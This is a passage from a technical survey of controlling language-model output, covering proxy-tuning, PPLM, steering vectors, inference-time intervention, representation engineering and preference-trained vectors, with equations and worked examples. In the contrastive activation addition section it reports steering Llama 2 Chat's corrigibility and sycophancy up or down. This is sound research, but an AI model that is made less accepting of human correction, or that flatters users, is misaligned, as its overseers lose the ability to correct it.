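Proxy-tuning affects some tokens in a text more than others. In worked arithmetic solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen tokens by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it states the result. On TruthfulQA, the words it promoted most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". Both results support the view that tuning for chat mostly changes a model's style and how it approaches a problem, and adds little knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues likewise found that their method changed a few token probabilities greatly and left most nearly unchanged.

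### Changing the strength after training

The same mathematics can adjust a model that has already been tuned. In 2024, Tianlin Liu and colleagues proposed decoding-time realignment, which combines a tuned model with its own reference model:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the tuned model, and values above 1 go further in the direction of tuning. If the tuned model is the exact optimum for a penalty $\beta$, the new distribution is the optimum for $\beta/\alpha$. Developers can therefore try several strengths without training a model for each. In the earlier three-continuation example, the base probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the strength-1 target was about 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Squaring the ratios of target to base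 probabilities, multiplying by the base probabilities and rescaling gives 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50, which matches the strength-2 target.

The result is exact only for complete texts and a perfectly trained model. Mixing the logits at each token during decoding approximates it. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 also magnify mistakes in the tuned model, just as a higher control strength magnified errors in a discriminator.

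The best control strength depends on what the user wants. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 in proxy-tuning and tested the model on TruthfulQA. Truthfulness kept rising with strength, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because strong control made the model decline to answer more often. Mitchell and colleagues mixed the implicit rewards of two small models, one tuned for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Changing the proportions moved the results smoothly between the two goals, and applying the mixture to a 70-billion-parameter model gave better trade-offs between them.

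### What the citations show

Proxy-tuning clearly descends from DExperts. Alisa Liu is the first author of both papers, and the later one states that it applies the DExperts equation. Yejin Choi is a co-author of both and of Holtzman and colleagues' 2018 paper on weighted decoding. GeDi just as clearly descends from CTRL, since Keskar and two of his CTRL co-authors worked on it. Liu and colleagues note that before DExperts, in 2019, Dou and colleagues had briefly explored adding and subtracting language models' predictions for machine translation.

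There is no such evidence for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues do not cite DExperts, GeDi, FUDGE or PPLM. Their contributions statement credits Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, which suggests that the idea came from reinforcement learning instead. Weighted regression methods train a model to imitate actions in proportion to an exponentiated reward, and two of the four works that Rafailov and colleagues cite for the reweighted optimum belong to that tradition. The similar ratios in DPO and DExperts therefore probably arose independently.

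DPO's references do connect it to controllable generation in another way. The other two works it cites for the optimum are by Korbak, Dymetman and their colleagues, whose research grew out of generation with distributional control. The connection is modest, because the older reinforcement learning papers already contained the result.

Emulated fine-tuning falls in between. Five of DPO's six authors wrote the October 2023 paper, which derives its formula from DPO's implicit reward. It cites contrastive decoding, a close relative of DExperts, but not DExperts itself. Liu and colleagues later pointed out that the formula is the same sum of logits as the DExperts equation, although DExperts aimed to remove toxicity and emulated fine-tuning aimed to separate what models learn in pretraining from what they learn in tuning.

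### Training the small model for its role

Proxy-tuning trains the small expert by itself, but the decoder uses it only in combination with two other models. *CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) removes this mismatch by including the large model and the small untuned model in the training loss. Both stay fixed while training adjusts the small expert to make the combined prediction correct. DPO also trains a model relative to a fixed reference, but it uses preferences instead of correct answers.

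With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, ordinary proxy-tuning averaged 70.58% accuracy over six language tasks. The tuned 7B model alone scored 70.62%, so proxy-tuning gained nothing on average from the larger model. CPT raised the average to 72.99%, while directly tuning the 13B model gave 76.49%. On a set of difficult science questions, ordinary proxy-tuning scored 50.17%, below the untuned 13B model's 53.85%, and CPT scored 55.85%.

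Training in this way requires many queries to the large model. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replaced most of them with predictions from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and how uncertain each estimate is. The Gaussian process learns from a small, varied set of examples to predict the large model's logits, and the training program queries the large model only when the uncertainty is high. The method raised average accuracy from 55.92% for the untuned model to 86.85%, with 1.38% as many queries as CPT.

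Adding logits also requires all the models to use the same vocabulary, which long restricted the choice of experts. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit that all the models share. They steered the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, which use a different vocabulary. On arithmetic problems, Llama alone scored 55.3% and the tuned OLMo model alone scored 51.9%, while the combination scored 76.6%. On a test of following instructions, the combination won 33.5% of comparisons, the same share as the tuned OLMo model alone.

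## Changing hidden activations: from gradient updates to steering vectors

Weighted decoding, value functions and pairs of experts all adjust probabilities that a language model has already computed. PPLM instead changes the hidden activations from which the model computes those probabilities. Activation steering also changes hidden activations, but it usually adds a vector prepared in advance, whereas PPLM computes a new change for every token.

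### PPLM, one token at a time

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network whose layers process each token using the tokens before it. For every earlier token, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token with the keys to determine how much of each value to use. The decoder keeps the keys and values in a cache, $H_t$, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Earlier text affects later predictions only through this cache, which is why PPLM changes the cached activations and no others. Dathathri and colleagues describe the effect as a gradual reinterpretation of the past.

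To produce one token, PPLM takes these steps:

1. It runs GPT-2 forward and uses the attribute model to estimate $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the text has the attribute.
2. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the cache would raise the log of that probability fastest.
3. It moves the cache a small distance in that direction and recalculates, for 3 to 10 updates in all.
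4. It runs GPT-2 forward again with the altered cache to get new next-token probabilities.
5. It blends these with the unmodified probabilities and samples a token.

If $\Delta H_t$ is the total change to the cache, which starts at zero, each update is

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

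Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The denominator, the gradient's length raised to the power $\gamma$, evens out step sizes. With $\gamma = 0$ a steeper gradient gives a longer step, and with $\gamma = 1$ every step has the same length. The method worked better when it changed only the activations for a window of recent tokens.

The attribute model for a topic is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 assigns to the words on a list. Raising this value also makes related words that aren't on the list more likely. In a sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list.

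For sentiment, the attribute model is a one-layer classifier whose input is the average of GPT-2's final activations over the text, including the next token. PPLM has not yet chosen that token, and it can't compute a gradient through a choice between separate tokens, so it feeds GPT-2 a mixture of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate of the next activation.

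### Two safeguards against fooling the classifier

Gradient updates can raise a classifier's score without making the attribute more apparent to a reader. Researchers had already found that image classifiers can confidently mislabel images that look meaningless or almost unchanged to people. Dathathri and colleagues expected unchecked updates to produce similar "adversarial or fooling examples" as the text became improbable under GPT-2.

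They added two safeguards. One is a KL term in the update, which pulls the altered next-token distribution back towards the original. A coefficient of 0.01 worked well for most tasks. The other is the blend in step 5, a geometric mean of the altered distribution $\tilde p$ and the original $p$:

$$p_{\text{final}}(x_i) \propto \tilde p(x_i)^{g}\,p(x_i)^{1-g} = p(x_i)\left(\frac{\tilde p(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\right)^{g}$$

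They usually set $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95. The right-hand side is the formula for decoding-time realignment from the previous section, with a strength slightly below 1.

The blend matters most for tokens to which GPT-2 assigned a very low probability. Suppose the updates raise one token's probability from 0.1% to 50% and reduce another's from 50% to 25%. Without the blend, the decoder would sample the first token twice as often as the second. With $g = 0.9$, it would sample them about equally often. If the first token had started at 20% instead, the decoder would still sample it about 1.7 times as often as the second.

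PPLM can also generate several complete samples, discard repetitive ones and keep the sample that the attribute model scores highest. This ranking step needs no gradients and also works on samples from unmodified GPT-2.

### What the human annotators found

Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants, which used the updates, the ranking, both, or neither. Each variant generated 420 texts on seven topics and 90 texts with a target sentiment. Three of the nine annotators judged each pair of texts. A majority vote decided whether a text had the target topic or sentiment, and its fluency score was the average of three ratings from 1 to 5.

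| Variant | On topic | Fluency, topic task | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Updates and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the updates. For sentiment, ranking alone did about as well as the updates alone, probably because GPT-2 often writes positive or negative text by chance, so there are already good texts to select. The updates alone made the sentiment texts noticeably less fluent. The experiment varied the updates and the ranking but not the two safeguards, so it doesn't show how much either safeguard contributed.

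In separate comparisons, PPLM with ranking was on topic in 56.0% of cases and CTRL in 50.0%. CTRL did slightly better on sentiment, at 76.7% to 70.0%. PPLM therefore roughly matched CTRL, which had been trained from the start to accept control codes.

Weighted decoding scored 35.7% on topics against PPLM's 47.8%, and 18.9% on sentiment against 61.1%. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting meaning inside the model works better than reweighting its output. For topics, though, their weighted decoding favoured only the listed words and could not promote related ones. FUDGE later beat PPLM on a topic task while changing only the output probabilities, so the weakness was probably in how their weighted decoding scored words.

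PPLM could also reduce toxicity by following the gradient of a toxicity classifier downwards. When GPT-2 was prompted with nonsense strings designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary openings, it fell from 10% to 6% for texts beginning with "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

### A vector for every sentence

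PPLM needs several forward and backward passes for each token, which makes it slow. A vector that developers could compute once and reuse would avoid nearly all of this computation.

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) asked whether adding the right vector to a frozen GPT-2's hidden activations could make it reproduce any given sentence. For each sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible. They called the result a steering vector.

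Adding the vector in the middle layers made the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 reproduce sentences almost perfectly, with scores of 99 to 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text. Adding it at the input embeddings lowered the score to 34, and adding it just before the final logits lowered it to 7. Subramani and colleagues suggested that methods that modify the output, such as DExperts, might improve if they modified earlier layers instead. But reproducing an exact sentence is a different task from shifting the probability of an attribute, which DExperts can do with fairly small changes to the logits.

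They then averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive sentences and subtracted the average for 100 negative ones. Adding this difference to the vector of a negative sentence could reverse the sentence's sentiment. For example, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty" when they multiplied the difference by 1.5. Smaller multipliers left the sentence unchanged, and high ones often caused repetition.

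This work had roots in a paper older than PPLM, *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019), which Subramani had also worked on. That paper used a trainable vector to make an ordinary language model generate chosen sentences. Dathathri and colleagues cited it as interesting but tangential. In the 2022 paper, Subramani and colleagues list PPLM among the successes that led them to manipulate hidden states.

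### Steering by subtraction

Activation addition removed the gradient search. Turner and colleagues take the difference between a model's residual stream activations on two short prompts at a single layer. The residual stream is the running total of vectors to which each layer adds its output. When the model later processes a user's prompt, they multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at the same layer.

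In one test, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". Adding the difference to GPT-2 XL's activations at the best layer made more than 90% of its continuations mention weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering had a much smaller effect on toxicity, lowering the average score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3.

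A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. Their steering vector for a layer is the difference of means:

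$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{+} - h_j^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_j^{+}$ and $h_j^{-}$ are the activations at the answer letter for the two versions of question $j$. During generation, the method replaces each activation $h$ after the user's prompt with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the control strength.

GPT-2 XL's activations have 1,600 numbers each. If they had only two, three pairs might look like this:

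| Pair | With the behaviour | With its opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (3, 1). It moves an activation of (1, 1) to (4, 2) at strength 1 and to (−2, 0) at strength −1. If the developer had used only the first pair, the second number would have moved in the wrong direction.

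Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, which in their questions meant accepting changes people want to make to the model. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and fell slightly whether they added or subtracted the vector. When GPT-4 rated free-form answers instead, the vectors moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction.

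Llama 2 Chat had already gone through RLHF, so these experiments also show that steering can change a model after preference fine-tuning. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

### A probe's gradient is nearly a steering vector

Inference-time intervention is mathematically closest to PPLM. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) starts from a finding about LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, could often distinguish true answers from false ones in the 7-billion-parameter model, even though the model itself wrote false answers. On TruthfulQA, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model.

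Li and colleagues trained one probe for every attention head, a part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, but many did no better than chance. They shifted the activations of only the heads with the most accurate probes. They measured the shift in standard deviations so that one strength setting would suit heads whose activations differed in scale. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

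They tried two main directions for the shift, the difference between the average true and false activations and the probe's own weights. Shifting along the weights, they point out, is equivalent to taking one gradient step to make the probe more confident that the answer is true. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, worked out the connection with PPLM. Suppose that the probe's probability is $p(a \mid h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability. Then

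$$\nabla_h \log p(a \mid h) = \left(1 - p(a \mid h)\right)\theta$$

The direction $\theta$ is the same for every input, and only the length of the step varies. In the two-number example, suppose a probe computes the log-odds of the behaviour as $3h_1 + h_2 - 9$. At (1, 1) the probability of the behaviour is 0.7%, so the gradient is almost the full (3, 1). At (4, 2) the probability is 99.3%, so the gradient is only about (0.02, 0.01). A steering vector of (3, 1) would move both activations by the same amount. It would push (4, 2), which already shows the behaviour, to (7, 3), further out than any of the original examples.

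PPLM's own normalisation can have a similar effect. With $\gamma = 1$, every gradient step for this probe has the same length, and one step is equivalent to adding a steering vector. This holds only if the probe is linear and reads the same activations that the method changes. PPLM's classifier reads GPT-2's final activations, but the updates change the cache, and the layers in between make the gradient's direction depend on the text.

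Chen and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7B suggest that the choice of direction matters. On a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, the unmodified model scored 29.6, a random direction 30.5, the probe's weights 34.1 and the difference of means 42.1. But the difference of means also moved the model's predictions much further, with a KL divergence of 0.28 compared with 0.06 for the probe's weights, so part of its advantage may come from stronger control.

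Chen and colleagues' own method combined several orthogonal directions and reached 50.2 with a divergence of only 0.05. Most of the gain came from changing the training data. Earlier probes had used activations from the end of each complete answer, but Chen and colleagues cut each answer off at a random point and labelled the fragment by whether the complete answer was true. FUDGE had trained its predictor on prefixes labelled in the same way for a similar reason, since both methods have to act before the text is finished.

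### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues compute a "reading vector" for a concept such as honesty by collecting activations from contrasting inputs, taking the differences between pairs, and finding the direction along which those differences vary most. This vector can be used as a detector, by measuring how far a new activation points along it, or as a steering vector.

They describe three ways to apply a vector $v$. The simplest adds or subtracts it. Another adds it with the sign that matches the activation's existing position, which amplifies whatever is there. The third removes the activation's component along $v$:

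$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

With $v = (3, 1)$, this turns (4, 3) into (−0.5, 1.5), which has no component left in the steering direction.

Steering can also test what a direction represents. A vector that predicts honesty might only be correlated with it, so Zou and colleagues recommend changing the activations and observing whether the behaviour changes too. In their test of memorisation, Llama 2 13B completed 89.3% of a set of well-known quotations word for word. After they subtracted a memorisation vector taken from literary openings, the share fell to 37.9%. With the same vector added instead, it was 84.5%, and with a vector of the same numbers in shuffled order, it was 87.4%. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. The shuffled vector's result is good evidence that the direction of the change mattered, not just its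 size.

A fixed reading vector shifts the activations in the same direction for every input. Zou and colleagues got significantly stronger control from a "contrast vector", which they computed for each input by running the model on it with two opposing instructions and subtracting the activations. This restored some of PPLM's sensitivity to the text, but also some of its extra computation. To avoid that computation, they trained a small set of extra weights to reproduce the effect, so the finished model needed no intervention during decoding.

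### What became of PPLM's safeguards

None of these methods originally kept the KL term or the geometric mean. Li and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, but only to help choose the steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of strengths after larger ones made the text worse. Turner and colleagues tuned the strength and the layer by experiment. Intervening at a single layer or a few attention heads was another way to limit the disturbance.

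Fooling examples are less of a worry with a difference-of-means steering vector than with PPLM. PPLM searches at every token for a change in activations that raises a classifier's score, so it can repeatedly exploit the classifier's mistakes. A difference of means is calculated from averages over real text, without any search. Even so, a large enough multiple of any vector takes activations outside the range the model normally produces, and nothing in the basic formula prevents that.

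### The older ancestry: word vectors, a sentiment neuron and probes

Turner and colleagues cite two earlier lines of work as forerunners of subtracting one activation from another. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". Image generation researchers later found directions that made generated faces smile.

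The "sentiment neuron" was a similar precedent in language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment, although the training data had no sentiment labels. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier that used all the units reached 92.88%.

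Holding the unit at 1 during generation produced positive reviews, and holding it at −1 produced negative ones, though the negative reviews sometimes included a positive sentence. This method controlled text at decoding time through a hidden activation more than two years before PPLM. Radford and colleagues presented their work as continuing research on word vectors, and Zou and colleagues cite their paper along with work on word vectors and probes.

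The founding papers on steering differ in how much credit they give PPLM:

| Method | Source of the direction | Credit given to PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent steering vectors (2022) | Gradient search for each sentence, then a difference of means | Among the reasons for changing hidden states |
| Inference-time intervention (2023) | Probe weights or a difference of means | Among the methods to which the idea goes back |
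| Activation addition (2023) | Difference between two prompts | "An early antecedent", in a revised version that also tests Llama 3 |
| Representation engineering (2023) | Main direction among paired differences | None in the discussion of related work |
| Contrastive activation addition (2023) | Difference of means over many pairs | None in the discussion of related work |

PPLM's documented influence therefore covers the general idea of controlling a frozen model through its activations, but not the difference of means, which has clear precedents in work on word vectors and images. PPLM may have influenced Panickssery and colleagues indirectly, since they built on activation addition and Turner co-authored both papers.

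### Making the strength depend on the input

A fixed vector changes text that already has the attribute as much as text that lacks it. From 2024, several groups again varied the steering strength with the input, but without returning to gradients during decoding.

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, who call PPLM "a seminal work", treated this as a problem in control theory. They train a probe for toxicity at every layer and leave an activation alone unless the probe's estimate exceeds a limit $p$. If it does, they make the smallest change that brings the estimate down to $p$. When $s(h)$ is the log-odds that the text is acceptable and $w$ is the probe's direction, the change is

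$$\Delta h = \frac{\log(1/p - 1) - s(h)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

The earlier probe can illustrate this if we treat the behaviour it detects as acceptable text. At (1, 1), the log-odds are −5. With a limit of 50%, the formula adds (1.5, 0.5), which moves the activation to (2.5, 1.5), on the boundary. An activation of (4, 2) already meets the limit, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the altered activation satisfies the limit. The guarantee applies to the probe's estimate, so text that the probe misclassifies can still be toxic. To get a simple formula, they find the smallest change at each layer separately, which may not be the smallest change for the network as a whole.

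Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separated the decision about when to steer from the method of steering. For each token and layer, a classifier estimates the probability $q(h)$ that the activation comes from unwanted text. The new activation is a mixture of the original and the steered version $T(h)$:

$$h' = \left(1 - q(h)\right)h + q(h)\,T(h)$$

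If steering only adds a vector $v$, the change is $q(h)\,v$. For a probe that distinguishes only wanted from unwanted text, $q(h)$ is $1 - p(a \mid h)$. If $v$ is also the probe's own direction, the change equals the gradient in Chen and colleagues' formula. The gate then restores the part of PPLM's gradient that a fixed vector leaves out. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues do not mention PPLM in their account of earlier steering methods, so they probably reached this form independently. In practice, they estimate $v$ separately from the gate.

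They trained the gate on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences and tested it with three steering methods. To keep the comparison fair, they chose settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 3%. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, contrastive activation addition reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate reduced it further, to 9.8%. The gate lowered toxicity for all three steering methods on all three models.

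The improvement over other adaptive methods was less consistent. CAST, which switches steering on or off according to the input, reached 11.1% on the same model, a better result than the gate achieved with either of the other two steering methods.

In an experiment on steering a model away from the subject of bananas, one prompt began a story about an old man living in a forest. Ordinary steering with a fixed vector made the model continue with text about computer code. With the gate, the model continued the story, even at twice the overall strength.

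In a further version, gradient descent trained the gate and the steering function together. The training loss included a penalty for changing the activations of neutral text. This penalty serves a similar purpose to PPLM's KL term, but it applies to activations during training instead of output probabilities during decoding.

### Training a steering vector on preferences

A difference of means describes how two sets of activations differ, but adding it may not be the most effective way to change what the model writes. In 2024, Cao and colleagues instead trained a steering vector for its effect on the output. Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), applies DPO's loss to the vector and leaves the model's weights frozen.

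For each instruction $x$, the training data contain an ordinary response $y$ and a response $y^c$ that shows the wanted behaviour. If $p_v$ is the model with the vector added and $p$ is the unmodified model, the loss depends on

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p_v(y^c \mid x)}{p(y^c \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_v(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

This is the difference between two implicit rewards, with the steered model in place of DPO's tuned model. Training adjusts the vector to make $\Delta$ large. Some training steps subtract the vector instead and treat the ordinary response as the preferred one, so that the same vector can increase the behaviour when added and suppress it when subtracted.

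*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison with the unmodified model limits BiPO. Users often want steering to produce text the original model would almost never write, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer to a programming question, and keeping the steered model close to the original makes that harder.

Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), removes the unmodified model's probabilities from the two ratios and uses them instead to set the weight of the steered response. If the unmodified model's log-probability is −40 for the ordinary response and −100 for the steered one, the steered response gets a weight of 60, the difference between them. If the unmodified model already gives the steered response the higher probability, the weight is 1.

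To suppress a behaviour, RePS removes the activation's component along the vector when that component is positive, much like Zou and colleagues' third operation, instead of simply subtracting the vector. Wu and colleagues used 72 pairs of responses for each concept and tested Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. RePS outperformed BiPO and vectors trained only to imitate the steered responses. It also came closer to matching prompting, which had outperformed earlier steering methods.

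Preference training uses gradients again, but only to prepare the vector, so steering still takes little computation during decoding. It also raises again the question behind PPLM's safeguards of how far steering should move a model from its original behaviour. Dathathri and colleagues wanted fluent text on ordinary topics, for which GPT-2's own probabilities were a useful guide. Wu and colleagues wanted some outputs that the original model considers very unlikely, so they let the vector move the model further away. A year later, Entesari and colleagues instead penalised such movement.

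## Why control moved into training: cost, access and combined attributes

A prepared steering vector adds almost no computation to text generation, but most earlier decoding-time methods required extra computation for every token. Preference fine-tuning does its extra computation before anyone uses the model. This probably helps explain why it became the standard way to shape chatbots, even though decoding-time control left the large model's weights unchanged.

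### Paying once or paying for every token

In the DExperts paper, Liu and colleagues timed several methods on one GPU as GPT-2 Large wrote continuations of up to 20 tokens:

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original or fine-tuned | 0.094 | 1.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
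| DExperts, large experts | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

PPLM took about 100 times as long as DExperts with medium experts. A fine-tuned GPT-2 runs as fast as the original, because fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not the number of calculations.

By a rough calculation, the extra time spent on decoding-time control can soon exceed the time spent on training. The large non-toxic expert in DExperts was the same size as the base model and took 14 hours and 35 minutes to train. If fine-tuning the base model took as long, the extra 0.24 seconds that DExperts needs for each continuation would add up to the same amount after about 220,000 continuations, or 4.4 million tokens. A popular chatbot would pass that number very quickly. DExperts also needs time to train its experts before it can be used.

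The simple fine-tuning of the time gave weaker control than decoding-time methods. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text, it produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 36% of prompts, compared with 13% for their decoding-time method, DExperts, with large experts. They pointed out that such training can steer a model towards wanted text but not away from unwanted text. Preference fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation, because it also trains the model against rejected responses.

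The overhead shrinks when the controlled model is much larger than the models that steer it. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter models made generation take about 2.4 times as long as with a directly tuned model of the same size. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it took only about 1.5 times as long. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. A pilot test that ran them at the same time reached a speed similar to a tuned model's, but used three GPUs instead of one.

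Mitchell and colleagues sped up emulated fine-tuning with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. Their small chat model drafted each block, and the large and small untuned models then checked whether all three models combined would have chosen the same tokens. The small chat model and the combination agree on most tokens, so little drafting is wasted. On one set of questions, the speed rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, nearly 2.5 times as fast, with no change in the output. A tuned 70-billion-parameter model alone produced 9.3 tokens per second, but this comparison favors emulated fine-tuning, because speculative decoding can speed up an ordinary model too.

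### Access to probabilities

Decoding-time methods need different levels of access to a model. PPLM and activation steering need its hidden activations. DExperts needs only its next-token probabilities, so an outside user can apply it to a model with private weights if the company running the model shares those probabilities.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface, which returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They reweighted those tokens and ignored the rest. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same improvement as on GPT-2. The experts used for the reweighting were GPT-2 models, so experts did not have to be built from the model they controlled.

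Three years later, Liu and colleagues had much less access to the model when they applied proxy-tuning to GPT-3.5. The interface returned only the top five log-probabilities. It also started a new reply with every request, so they couldn't add a chosen token and ask the model to continue, which restricted them to one-token answers. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, with a small expert trained on relevant articles, and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The small models therefore supplied useful information, but choosing a single token is a much more limited use than steering whole passages.

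A list of only the top five token probabilities also rules out some of the changes that make these methods useful. In another experiment, a small expert model had learned to put four hash signs before the final answer to an arithmetic problem. Proxy-tuned Llama 2 models did this in more than 99.7% of their answers, although the untuned models would rarely have done so. If such a token is missing from the top five, the decoder has no base probability to raise.

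Anyone running an open-weight model can read all its probabilities and activations. An outside user of a closed model sees only what the provider's interface returns, which may be a short list of log-probabilities or just the text. Liu and colleagues urged companies to share output probabilities so that users could customise models whose weights remain private. In *Collab*, Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) still described model parameters as inaccessible in many industry applications.

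These limits apply only to outside users. A company can always read its own model's probabilities, so lack of access can't explain why the companies chose training, though it probably explains why their customers rarely used decoding-time control.

### Asking for an attribute in words

Instruction-following models gave those customers a simpler option. Someone who wants a cheerful reply can ask for one, without a classifier, an expert or any access to probabilities. A developer can put a standing request in the system prompt, the text a chat model receives before the user's message. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2's chat models on TruthfulQA with a system prompt that asked for honest answers and told the models not to give false information when they didn't know. They report that the prompt dramatically improved performance. Preference fine-tuning thus made many attributes available at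 once, including some that nobody had trained a separate control for.

Users can ask for a "slightly" or "extremely" formal answer, but they can't set the strength numerically in words, so the size of the change depends on how the model interprets the request. *REAR* (2026) adds a numerical setting by treating the model's output as a compromise between two rewards, one for answering the question and one for satisfying the stated preference. Comparing the model with and without the preference in its prompt isolates the second reward, and the user can then adjust its weight. REAR therefore uses the same model for both roles that DExperts gave to separate models.

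*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compares two opposing prompts, one that encourages an attribute and one that discourages it. GPT-4 writes the prompts from examples of high- and low-scoring responses. The contrast also helped models already trained with reinforcement learning. On one dataset, it raised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores for a PPO-tuned Phi-2 model from 0.72 to 1.05. Reward models supplied these scores and also helped choose the prompts, so human readers might see a smaller improvement.

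### Documented reasons and inferred ones

The papers document the running times and the limits on access, but not why companies chose preference fine-tuning, so it is an inference that these factors led to the choice. When researchers discuss the cost of training, they usually present it as a reason to avoid training, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does.

The same paper also provides direct evidence that training can give better results than decoding-time control. It compared the two approaches on 1,024 prompts from a safety dataset, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, both when separate helpfulness and harm models judged the responses and when GPT-4o-mini did. This method changes a model's weights to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm. According to the separate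 models, the token-level decoding methods made responses less helpful than with no control. Best-of-K sampling came closer to the fine-tuned models.

The most likely explanation combines these factors. A company that serves one general-purpose model to many users can spread the cost of training over an enormous number of tokens, and its users can request most attributes in the prompt. Training is harder to justify if each user wants a different compromise between objectives, because each trained model then produces far fewer tokens.

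### Adding attributes together

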